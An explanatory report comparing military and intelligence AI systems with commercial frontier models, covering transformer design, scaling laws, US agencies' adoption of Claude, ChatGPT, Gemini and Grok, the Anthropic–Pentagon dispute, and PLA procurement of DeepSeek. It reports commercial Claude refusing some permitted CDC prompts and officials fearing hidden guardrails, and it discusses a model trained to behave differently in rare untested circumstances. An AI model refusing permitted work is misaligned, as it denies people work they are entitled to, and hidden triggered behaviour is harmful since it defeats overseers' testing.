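# Do Military and Intelligence AI Systems Use the Same Methods as Commercial Frontier Models?

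## What counts as a different architecture

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to translate intercepted messages, search satellite images, plan operations, find targets and steer drones. Most of these systems are at least partly secret. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell general-purpose models to the public, and the most capable of these at any given time are called frontier models. Researchers know a fair amount about how frontier models work, partly because some developers publish their models.

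Military and intelligence AI systems may use the same methods as commercial frontier models, or designs that states have developed themselves. The difference matters for arms control and export policy, because a government that wants to stop a capability from spreading needs to know whether others would need a scientific idea, a file, a stock of chips or a collection of data to acquire it.

In the technical sense, a model architecture is the design of the neural network itself, as distinct from its training, its data or the software around it. People often ask whether the military has "a different architecture", but the question is hard to answer because they use the word for anything from the mathematics of a network to the data center that houses the servers.

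### How developers make a model

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model takes in text cut into tokens (short words or fragments of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. During training, a computer feeds text through the network, measures how far the predictions fall from the token that followed, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The final parameter values are the model's weights. They can be stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run and alter the model. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download this file, while others keep it on their own servers and sell access to the model.

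Nearly all large language models share one network design, the transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. Many earlier language networks were recurrent, meaning they processed a sentence token by token while keeping a running memory. A transformer takes in many tokens together and uses an operation called attention to compute, for each one, how much weight to give the others. Further arithmetic processes the result, and the network repeats the two steps dozens of times. In the paper's tests, the transformer translated better than the best earlier systems and took much less time to train, because a computer can process the tokens in parallel.

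The design has changed less since then than the pace of product launches suggests. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* compares GPT-2 (2019) with DeepSeek V3 (2024) and Llama 4 (2025) and finds them structurally similar. The largest change is the mixture-of-experts layout, in which a small routing component sends each token through only a few of many parallel blocks. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* tallies 138 model entries. Only one has no attention, while 23 mix attention with linear or recurrent-style layers that need less computation, and eight combine it with newer recurrent blocks.

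That tally is good evidence about published models but weak evidence about others. Raschka's *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery* explains that the collection draws on technical reports and configuration files that developers release, and that it leaves out models' vision and audio parts. The collection does not include the designs that OpenAI or Anthropic keep private, or anything classified.

Training proceeds in stages. The first, pretraining, is usually by far the largest. The network learns to predict the next token across a broad mass of text, which produces a foundation model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the full sequence for an open-weight model with 16 billion parameters. Pretraining covered 7.1 trillion tokens. The developers then ran a "mid-training" stage on about 100 billion tokens weighted towards science and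 reasoning, and extended the length of text the model can handle at once from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. Next came fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, and then preference tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

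Other developers follow much the same order. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, compares the published recipes of the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 and finds that both use imitation followed by reinforcement, with DeepSeek repeating the sequence once. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), both general-purpose and specialised frontier models now include mid-training, but developers have published little about how they do it. In that paper's experiment, 500 billion tokens of mid-training raised a model's score on a software repair test from 60.7 to 64.5, with identical fine-tuning afterwards. Mid-training would be a natural point for a government to add a large archive of its own without paying for pretraining again.

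Two further practices make it harder to trace where a system came from. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. The new model has its own weights and may have a different network design, so it can look independently developed even if much of its ability comes from a commercial product. Edge deployment means running a model on a device in the field, such as a laptop or a drone, instead of in a data centre. It favours small models. Raschka's *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* describes two versions of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 for phones and embedded devices. The smaller does roughly the computation of a 2.3-billion-parameter model, and its later layers reuse intermediate results from earlier ones to save memory. Such a model looks different from a frontier model in a data centre, but it is still a transformer.

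### Five layers at which systems can differ

A state system can differ from commercial practice in its network design, training method, data and weights, surrounding software, or hardware. These layers are largely independent.

Suppose an intelligence agency needs help with a language that few of its staff speak. Its engineers download an open-weight transformer and fine-tune it, using a standard procedure, on decades of intercepted calls, each with a translator's corrections. They write software that links every translated sentence to the original recording and hides passages from readers without the right clearance. For listening posts abroad, they build a sealed computer with a custom speech-processing chip and keep it on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the public internet.

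| Layer | What belongs to it | The invented translation assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Network design | Type and arrangement of the network's layers | Ordinary: a published transformer |
| Training method | Order of the stages, what each one rewards | Ordinary: standard fine-tuning |
| Data and weights | Training material and the numbers that result | Secret and unique |
| Surrounding software | Search tools, instructions, access rules, links to other systems | Secret and unique |
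| Hardware | Chips, computers and the networks that join them | Secret and unique |

No company sells this system and no other state has a copy, so an official could truthfully call it unlike anything on the market. But an engineer from a commercial laboratory would recognise the network and the training code within minutes. If a rival stole the system, the serious loss would be the weights and the intercepts, because the method is already public.

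Osiris is a real system that partly resembles the example. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies used it. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) developed the tool to write annotated summaries of openly available material and answer follow-up questions about it. Osiris ran on several commercial models, which Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's technology chief, declined to name. The CIA had therefore built its own software layer on top of commercial models. Mulchandani also would not say whether the agency used generative AI for anything major on classified networks, so this case does not show what ran there.

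Whether a military system's architecture counts as different also depends on what it is compared with. Many image-recognition systems, including some on drones, use convolutional networks, which pass small filters across a picture. These networks differ in design from large language models, but they are not unique to the military, since civilian cameras and factories use them too.

### The 2022 scaling law

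The phrase "scaling methods" refers to the practice of improving a model by enlarging the network, the data and the computation together, guided by measurements on smaller models. A scaling law is the formula that comes out of those measurements. The best known dates from 2022, when Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted this equation to the results:

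L(N,D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the error added by the network's finite size, and the third is the error added by training on a finite amount of text. The published coefficients are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

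Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations in the forward pass, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more in the backward pass, which calculates how to correct the parameters. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations.

With a fixed amount of computation, a developer has to choose between a larger network and more text. Under an earlier scaling law, a developer with ten times the computation would make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of computation as the older Gopher, which had 280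 billion parameters. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad exam of school and university subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb.

The rule gives the model size and amount of training data for a given amount of computation, such as the 10^26 operations that lawmakers have used as a regulatory threshold. If D = 20N, then 6ND equals 120N². Setting 120N² equal to 10^26 gives an N of about 9.1 × 10^11, which means roughly 0.9 trillion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. The published formula then gives a loss of about 1.80, against 1.94 for Chinchilla. Using about 170 times as much computation as Chinchilla thus cuts the avoidable part of the error, the part above 1.69, by a little more than half.

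### What later work changed

The example is too old to serve as a recipe for a 2026 model. Its coefficients were the first part to be corrected. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published graph and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had added to the error. Taken literally, the 2022 coefficients recommend about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts how the 2022 team trained Chinchilla. The refit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37, and brings the recommendation back to about 20.

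A deeper objection is that the equation treats network size and data as if they acted separately. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) raises the sum of the two penalties to a further power, so that each affects the other, and reports errors 1.5 to 3 times smaller. At frontier budgets, its best ratio of tokens to parameters differs from that of the Chinchilla form by a factor of a hundred. The finding that returns are slow and regular has held up better than the ratio. In both the Chinchilla data and a later set, *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) finds that the avoidable error falls with about the sixth root of training compute, so halving it would take about 64 times as much compute.

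Developers also depart from the ratio on purpose. It minimises the compute used in training but ignores the compute needed to run the model, which is lower for small models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. A military that wants a capable model on a laptop in the field has the same incentive, so an unusually small and heavily trained military model would not be evidence of a separate method.

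The 2022 law covers pretraining only, and two other uses of computation have since become important. One is reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours measuring it and found that success rates follow an S-shaped curve:

gain = greatest possible gain × 1 / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

Here C is the computation used so far, C_mid is the amount at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and s is the steepness of the curve. Most recipe choices changed how fast performance rose. A few changed its ceiling. For example, greater numerical precision in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A commercial or military laboratory could keep such a detail secret and benefit from it, so secret know-how is more likely in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.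 The computation used for reinforcement learning increased more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models.

The other is the computation a model uses when answering, either to work longer on a question or to produce several attempts and select among them. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), a small model with extra computation outperformed one 14 times larger on problems where the small model already had some success. Training compute alone is therefore now a poorer guide to what a system can do.

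Scaling methods can also be used with networks other than transformers. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to game-playing agents with convolutional networks. The 6ND rule for estimating training compute fails for such networks, so they counted operations per video frame instead. In both games they studied, small runs predicted the results of runs up to a hundred times larger. They doubt that such laws exist for every task. Still, a state could use a network unlike a language model's and scale it with the methods commercial developers use.

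*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the transformer with the LSTM, the leading recurrent design before it. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. The tested refinements to the transformer since 2017 mostly cut computation by less than a factor of two each, and their effect did not grow with scale. All the networks had fewer than 30 million parameters, so any figure for frontier models is an extrapolation. Still, the results suggest that a military transformer with its own variant of attention would be a different architecture only in a pedantic sense. A replacement as far ahead of the transformer as the transformer was of the LSTM would be a strategic asset, especially for whoever had the most computing power.

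### The two views in testable form

One view is that state AI systems use network designs and training methods found in published or commercial work, and differ only in their data, weights, software or hardware. The opposing view is that at least some important state systems depend for their performance on a network design or training method that no commercial developer has.

| What to look at | If states use the same methods | If states have designs of their own |
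|---|---|---|
| Network design | Papers, contracts and leaked files describe transformers and other published networks | They describe networks unknown in the open literature, or such networks surface years later |
| Training method | Agencies fine-tune existing models; recruits need only standard skills | Agencies pretrain from scratch by unpublished procedures |
| Data and weights | Secret data, but weights that descend from a commercial or open-weight model | Secret data, and weights with no outside ancestor |
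| Surrounding software | Custom-built | Custom-built |
| Hardware | Agencies compete with companies for the same chips | State data centres of frontier size, or special chips that suit an unusual network |
| Abilities | State systems improve soon after commercial releases and suffer when a supplier withdraws | State systems do things that commercial models cannot, or match them with far less computation |

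Secret data and custom software don't show whether a system's architecture is different, because they are found both in systems that share the commercial architecture and in systems that don't. Officials and contractors nevertheless mention them most often. What a system was developed from, the chips it runs on and the timing of its improvements are better evidence.

Some early observations fit the first column. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that a shortage of Nvidia's newest chips had kept the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others from testing or using the latest versions of ChatGPT on classified networks. The shortage would have mattered less to agencies with an equivalent model of their own, although they might want both. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) treats military intelligence and targeting as a present use of commercial foundation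 models. The AI Now Institute, which published the paper, notes that some firms offer models with commercial pretraining to armed forces and offer no exclusively military version. This is stronger evidence of what companies offer than of what agencies run.

Reports of "access" are also ambiguous. When an NSA official spoke in August 2026 of talks with frontier model companies, Defense One (2026) noted that "access" could mean using a company's service, running a copy of a model inside a government environment, or receiving a model to test the security of classified networks. Only the second arrangement puts a commercial model on the government's own machines.

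The opposing view has a good precedent in cryptography, where the NSA for years developed mathematics that outsiders did not know. An unpublished idea about neural networks could stay secret in the same way, especially if a small team tested it on small models. Showing that it works in a training run of 10^26 operations would be harder to hide, because the run would need a large data centre, and outsiders can look for the chip orders and electricity supply.

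## How US agencies adapt and run commercial language models

Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, is probably the best-documented commercial model on US government networks. A lawsuit led Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to explain in court how their arrangement works. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a version that Anthropic adapted for government customers.

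### From the developer to a classified network

Anthropic trains a model and gives a finished copy to the department or one of its main contractors, and a cloud company hosts that copy. On an air-gapped network, the copy has to include all the weights because software there cannot reach Anthropic's servers.

Before officials approve a new Claude model for operational use, the cloud company and the department test it. The testers enter prompts that resemble real tasks and compare the answers with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise the tests, and after deployment it cannot see what officials type. It also cannot patch a deployed model like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model, which replaces the old one after another round of tests.

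Security accreditation is a separate step. The department uses Impact Levels to rate cloud environments, meaning the computers and services around a model, so a model can move to a higher level without any change to its network or weights. Vincent (2026) explains in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that level 5 is the highest rating for environments that hold sensitive but unclassified data. Levels 6 and 7 are for classified networks, which can handle information up to the secret level, according to Martin (2026) in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. The government authorised Claude for levels 4 and 5 in June 2025. Anthropic also holds a Top Secret facility clearance, which it obtained after 18 months of vetting.

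The model then needs access to the agency's information. Palantir, a US data-analysis company, supplies the best-known software for this, the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 and which at first used AI mainly to recognise objects in images. Software of this kind usually works in a loop. It searches the databases that a user has permission to see, puts the relevant passages into the model's input together with instructions, and receives text back. That text may be a summary for the user or a request for another search. The model can therefore work on an intelligence report that was never in its training data, and the agency does not have to retrain it. (The Pentagon also has plans to let companies train models on classified data, which would change the weights.)

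According to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026), the military used Maven and Claude together in the war with Iran to sift classified data from satellites, surveillance and other sources. Citing the Washington Post, the Examiner reported that the systems suggested hundreds of targets and gave their precise locations. This account does not separate Claude's contribution from that of Maven's databases and image-recognition models, so it does not show that a language model found the targets by itself.

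### What the developers report changing

Anthropic describes Claude Gov as a custom set of models that refuse less often when a user gives them classified material. It says they are also better at understanding intelligence and defence documents, using languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpreting complex cybersecurity data. The company says it put them through the same safety testing as its other models.

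Developers ordinarily produce all four changes in behaviour by fine-tuning a model on suitable examples. Anthropic did not say in its announcement which method it used, but none of the changes would require a new kind of network. The versions differ in practice. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work.

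Claude Gov also has different safeguards. Anthropic's commercial safeguards can detect activity that the company considers harmful and sometimes intervene. The District Court found that the equivalent in Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the safeguard cannot affect the model's answers. The terms of use also differ. By January 2026, they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two prohibitions were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

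The published changes in OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil concern features and data handling. The Pentagon promised a "familiar commercial experience" built around chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot that users set up for a recurring task. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave Vincent the example of filling in travel forms. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that the service keeps data inside its own environment and that OpenAI does not train its models on that data. The military version of Grok, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, offers reasoning levels called auto, fast and expert.

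| Government version | What developers or officials report | Layer that differs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Fewer refusals of classified material; better with intelligence documents, languages and cybersecurity data; monitoring that cannot intervene | Weights, surrounding software |
| ChatGPT Mil | Data stays in the government environment; chat, files, projects, custom GPTs | Surrounding software |
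| Grok for Government | Selectable levels of reasoning | Surrounding software |
| Gemini for Government | Access through a government portal | Surrounding software |

No public source describes a different network design for any of these products, but that is weak evidence because the same companies also keep the designs of their commercial models private. The speed of delivery is better evidence. An official told the New York Times that the Defense Department had recently integrated a version of a Gemini model within four days of its commercial release (*U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer). Four days is too short to design and pretrain a separate frontier model. Google may have prepared the government copy before the public launch, but it would still have been a copy of the same model, perhaps with some fine-tuning.

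The official spoke anonymously and did not specify a network. Classified networks were short of chips in May, so four days may be typical only of unclassified networks, where the department can more easily use ordinary commercial cloud services.

The government's lawyer, James Harlow of the Justice Department, gave a similar account of what the Department of War buys. According to *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), a live report from a July 30 court hearing, he said the Department of War had never asked Anthropic for a special model and wanted to use the product without limits set by the company.

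### GenAI.mil and its limits

Most military staff use these models through GenAI.mil, a portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Gemini was the only model family at first, and ChatGPT Mil and Grok followed on August 31, 2026. All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, so users may enter sensitive but unclassified information. The Pentagon counted 1.3 million users by May. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports that deputy undersecretary James Mazol put the figure at 1.7 million in September, of whom about 500,000 used the portal nearly every day.

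Mazol also said that at the start of the second Trump administration, about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI and relied on "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. Mazol did not describe how these models worked. They may have been open-weight models with a government interface, in which case their network design was also public. Either way, the department had its own language tools, and its staff moved to commercial ones in large numbers once they could.

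The evidence for benefits is mostly anecdotal. One Pentagon official told the Washington Examiner that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used generative AI to write a set of operations orders in about six weeks, work that usually takes nine to twelve months. But *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that another official got as much done in 20 minutes with a paid Claude subscription at home as in four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil had no API (a connection through which other programs can call the model), it could not work inside an email inbox, and the official could not use it to build agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own).

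The last complaint seems to conflict with other statements. A senior official said in April that staff had created 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil, and a Pentagon task force was training sailors to build them in July. Officials may be using "agent" for different things, from a saved set of instructions in a chat portal to a far more complex program that can open files and send messages. The estimate of 20 minutes against four hours is one person's impression, but it suggests that the main difference between commercial and government use is the software around the model, and that the government's software was worse.

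Computing power is another limit. At the conference Harper covered, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that neither the department nor industry had enough of it. Stanley wants staff to match the size of the model to the task so that answering questions costs less. Mazol said the department would extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks and to special access programmes, which restrict access even more tightly.

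### The classified agreements and the dispute with Anthropic

Claude had earlier been the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified network. On May 1, 2026, the department signed agreements to bring in others. Martin lists seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup that develops open models. The Washington Examiner also lists Oracle. Some of these companies are model developers, while others are better known for cloud services or chips. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7 and allow "lawful operational use", although OpenAI required that its models run only in the cloud.

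Anthropic was missing from GenAI.mil because it and the department disagreed over terms. In autumn 2025 the department told the company that it could join only if it accepted all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences, and that AI lets the government do things in surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

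The department held that elected and appointed officials, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use what they buy. A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) said the boundaries of the two prohibited categories were unclear. The official added that the Pentagon could not negotiate individual uses with a company or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking some of them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth compared the situation to Raytheon, which does not dictate how the military may use its missiles.

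Anthropic refused the department's final terms on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and in early March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth relied on two statutes, which led to two court cases with opposite results. On August 27 the District Court ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for public criticism. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other statute. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the department's systems posed a national-security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The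 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree, but for now the ruling stands.

### Whether Anthropic can alter a deployed model

The dispute led to unusually detailed statements about who controls a commercial model once a military has it. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, wrote in the memorandum behind the designation that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He also warned of "drift", a decline in quality as the company introduced new data.

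In an appeal filing covered by Axios' *Anthropic*, the company replied that it had no visibility into a deployed model, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch". In its evidence to the District Court, Anthropic said that a deployed model is static and that the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. The government offered no evidence to the contrary, and Judge Lin found nothing in the government's records to explain how a backdoor would work.

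Anthropic's account fits how these models work. A model's weights do not change when it answers a question, and its developer has no channel for sending commands to a copy on an air-gapped network. Such a copy does not degrade by itself, though it can become outdated as the world changes.

The government later focused more on what Anthropic might do to a model before delivering it. At the July hearing, Harlow said that an inspector can take a rifle apart but cannot examine a frontier model in the same way. Harlow argued that the department needs the latest models, and that each new one could contain an undisclosed guardrail reflecting the company's moral views. Harlow cited the CDC refusals as an example of a guardrail blocking a permitted use. Michael Mongan, Anthropic's lawyer, replied that every frontier developer has the same privileged access to its models. Mongan added that a real saboteur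 would have accepted the government's terms and kept quiet, and that the government's change of argument was a sign of pretext.

The argument about delivery is technically stronger than the one about remote control. Testers can try only a sample of the possible prompts, and a developer could train a model to behave differently in rare circumstances that the tests miss. But the same is true of the models from OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI that replaced Claude. Judge Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left the department's lack of trust in Anthropic as the only difference. The appeals court majority still allowed the department to act on its assessment of the risk.

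Both sides assumed that the department receives a finished commercial product that it did not design and cannot fully inspect. They disagreed about whether the department could trust the supplier.

### Replacing Claude

The removal of Claude is a rough natural experiment. The Pentagon dropped the model over a contract dispute, not because it performed badly. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". If Maven and similar systems had depended on something unique to Claude's design, removing it should have forced a long redesign or made the systems visibly less capable.

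On March 5 the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until about September 1, to remove Anthropic's products. Officials and contractors then described how the removal was progressing.

| Date (2026) | Who | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| March 20 | Colonel Arlon Smith, US Marine Corps | The Marine Corps will not use Claude as part of Maven |
| July 30 | Harlow, Justice Department | Removal continues and should end by September 30 |
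| August | Pentagon officials | Other models have replaced Claude in close to 100% of the military systems that used it |
| September 10 | Michael | About 90% of the transition is complete; Maven moved "months ago" |
| October | Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief | The Pentagon has already replaced Claude, with no operational impact |

*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton) reports Smith's statement, and *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports Sankar's. The August figure, from The Philadelphia Inquirer, is higher than the one Michael gave weeks later. The officials may have counted different things, such as whole systems in one case and individual uses in the other, but neither figure came with a list. In early October the South Korean article *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), citing the BBC, reported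 that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude later than planned because so many systems contained it.

The department thus took about seven months to replace a model it had used on classified networks during a war. Replacing it in Maven apparently took less time. In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Michael said in September that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both.

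These sources are not neutral, because Michael led the campaign against Anthropic and Palantir sells the software in which the models run. None of the statements includes measurements from before and after the change, such as error rates in intelligence summaries. The comparison with ChatGPT is also uneven, because the department was installing new OpenAI models while it was phasing out Anthropic's. Users may have preferred the OpenAI product because its models were newer.

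Contractors' trade associations told the District Court that the government's actions had thrown work into disarray and that some members would have to re-engineer their products to keep their Pentagon contracts. In July the Air Force ordered its contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by September 1. Within a month it told them to disregard the order, though a Pentagon official called the new guidance temporary. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work relied on just one language model.

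Changing the model behind a system like Maven can be fairly quick because language models all accept and return text, so the databases, maps and access rules can stay as they are. Engineers still have to rewrite instructions tuned to the old model, test the new one and get it approved, which takes longer if a contractor has built many products around one supplier. Lockheed's answer and the trade associations' complaints are both consistent with this.

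The episode is good evidence that the Pentagon's main systems did not depend on a design found only in Claude. It does little to show whether Claude, ChatGPT and Grok have similar networks, since two quite different networks could be interchangeable in the same software. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake and said that the top priority was now to have several, because the leading developer can change from month to month. An official told Vincent that the department was building an "architecture" to prevent dependence on one vendor, meaning this arrangement of suppliers and software, not the design of a neural network.

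### How the NSA kept Mythos

The Pentagon found one Anthropic model, Mythos, much harder to give up. Anthropic announced it on April 7, about a month after the designation. Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic limited access to selected organisations and briefed several government agencies. Judge Lin's order cited news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos around mid-April.

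According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, officials said that the Pentagon did not allow Claude to be used for intelligence analysis or writing code but let the NSA use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis. The agency was testing the defences of US military networks and looking for weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Senior NSA officials had argued that finding and fixing vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without the model. A senior official who had recently left the government said that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament".

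In May, Michael described Mythos as "a separate national security moment" from the department's dispute with Anthropic, one that concerned the whole government. Judge Lin found the two positions hard to reconcile and wrote that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would collaborate with a company it considered an intolerable risk. When the judge asked at the July hearing whether any agencies had expanded their use of Claude, Harlow objected that the answer could involve confidential information.

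The NSA's record in cryptography makes it one of the most likely places to find an AI design unknown to companies, but in the spring and summer of 2026 it probably had no model of its own that matched Mythos at finding software flaws. Its senior officials argued that one of its core tasks would be far harder without a commercial model, though they had an obvious interest in keeping a useful tool. The agency could also have other models for other tasks.

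## Language models in China's armed forces

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, can obtain capable language models more easily than the Pentagon can. DeepSeek, Alibaba and several other Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so a military unit can copy the files onto an air-gapped network without negotiating terms with the developer, which may not even know. This makes a dispute like the one over Claude unlikely, and with it the kind of court papers that explained how the Pentagon uses that model. Outsiders rely instead on PLA requests for bids, patent applications and articles by military researchers.

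### What PLA units ask for

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines the largest sample of notices, more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, before DeepSeek became famous. The researchers, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, used keywords and a language model to select these from a larger set. They also used a language model to translate the requests, then read a large subset and checked it against the Chinese originals. They counted virtual-reality equipment and autonomous vehicles as AI-related, and did not tally requests by technique because many were too vague. Most budgets were small and the deadlines short, often three to six months. The researchers take this as a sign of experimentation, and they found no request for a major weapons system.

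DeepSeek began to appear in Chinese military procurement records in February 2025, the month after it released its R1 model. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in the procurement records of the PLA and China's defence industry by late May. Some of these references pointed to the same notice, but DeepSeek still appeared much more often than Alibaba's Qwen or ChatGLM, a model family from the company Zhipu and Tsinghua University.

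Later counts differ. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of distinct documents from the preceding six months that called for DeepSeek-based tools. These are a tiny share of the notices on the PLA's procurement site, which posts about 25,000 a day. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that named DeepSeek and one that named Qwen, and could not verify all the tenders in the Jamestown study. The size of the demand is therefore uncertain, but DeepSeek was the most commonly requested model in all three counts.

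In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick described individual requests from three years of notices in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In August 2025, a PLA unit wanted a system that would use a DeepSeek model to translate several languages, extract key information, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another buyer asked for a DeepSeek-based system to command a "cluster" of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui Province sought a cyber range, a practice network for training in attack and defence, that would work with DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Another request was for propaganda and "psychological attack" systems.

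A language model could not do all of this alone. DeepSeek's best-known models of the time, V3 and R1, accept only text, so a system that compares images would need a separate vision model. In the system for unmanned vehicles, DeepSeek would most likely turn a commander's order into instructions for other programs that steer the vehicles. Maven also uses a commercial language model as one component of a larger system.

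More recent notices name more developers. In November 2026 the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models, and IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the procurement records in it. In October 2024 the PLA wanted Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network, where staff could adapt them. In January 2026 it sought servers for a command system on which developers could work with both Qwen and DeepSeek. A request for comments in May listed DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and models from MiniMax, all of which had to run on an internal network with no internet connection. Another notice called for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and support clinical decisions. (The committees also cite a July 10 notice for a cyber range, in the same terms as the Anhui request,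 so the two may concern one project.)

A buyer who will accept either DeepSeek or Qwen wants a capable model that runs on local machines, rather than features unique to one model. Several companies can supply such a model.

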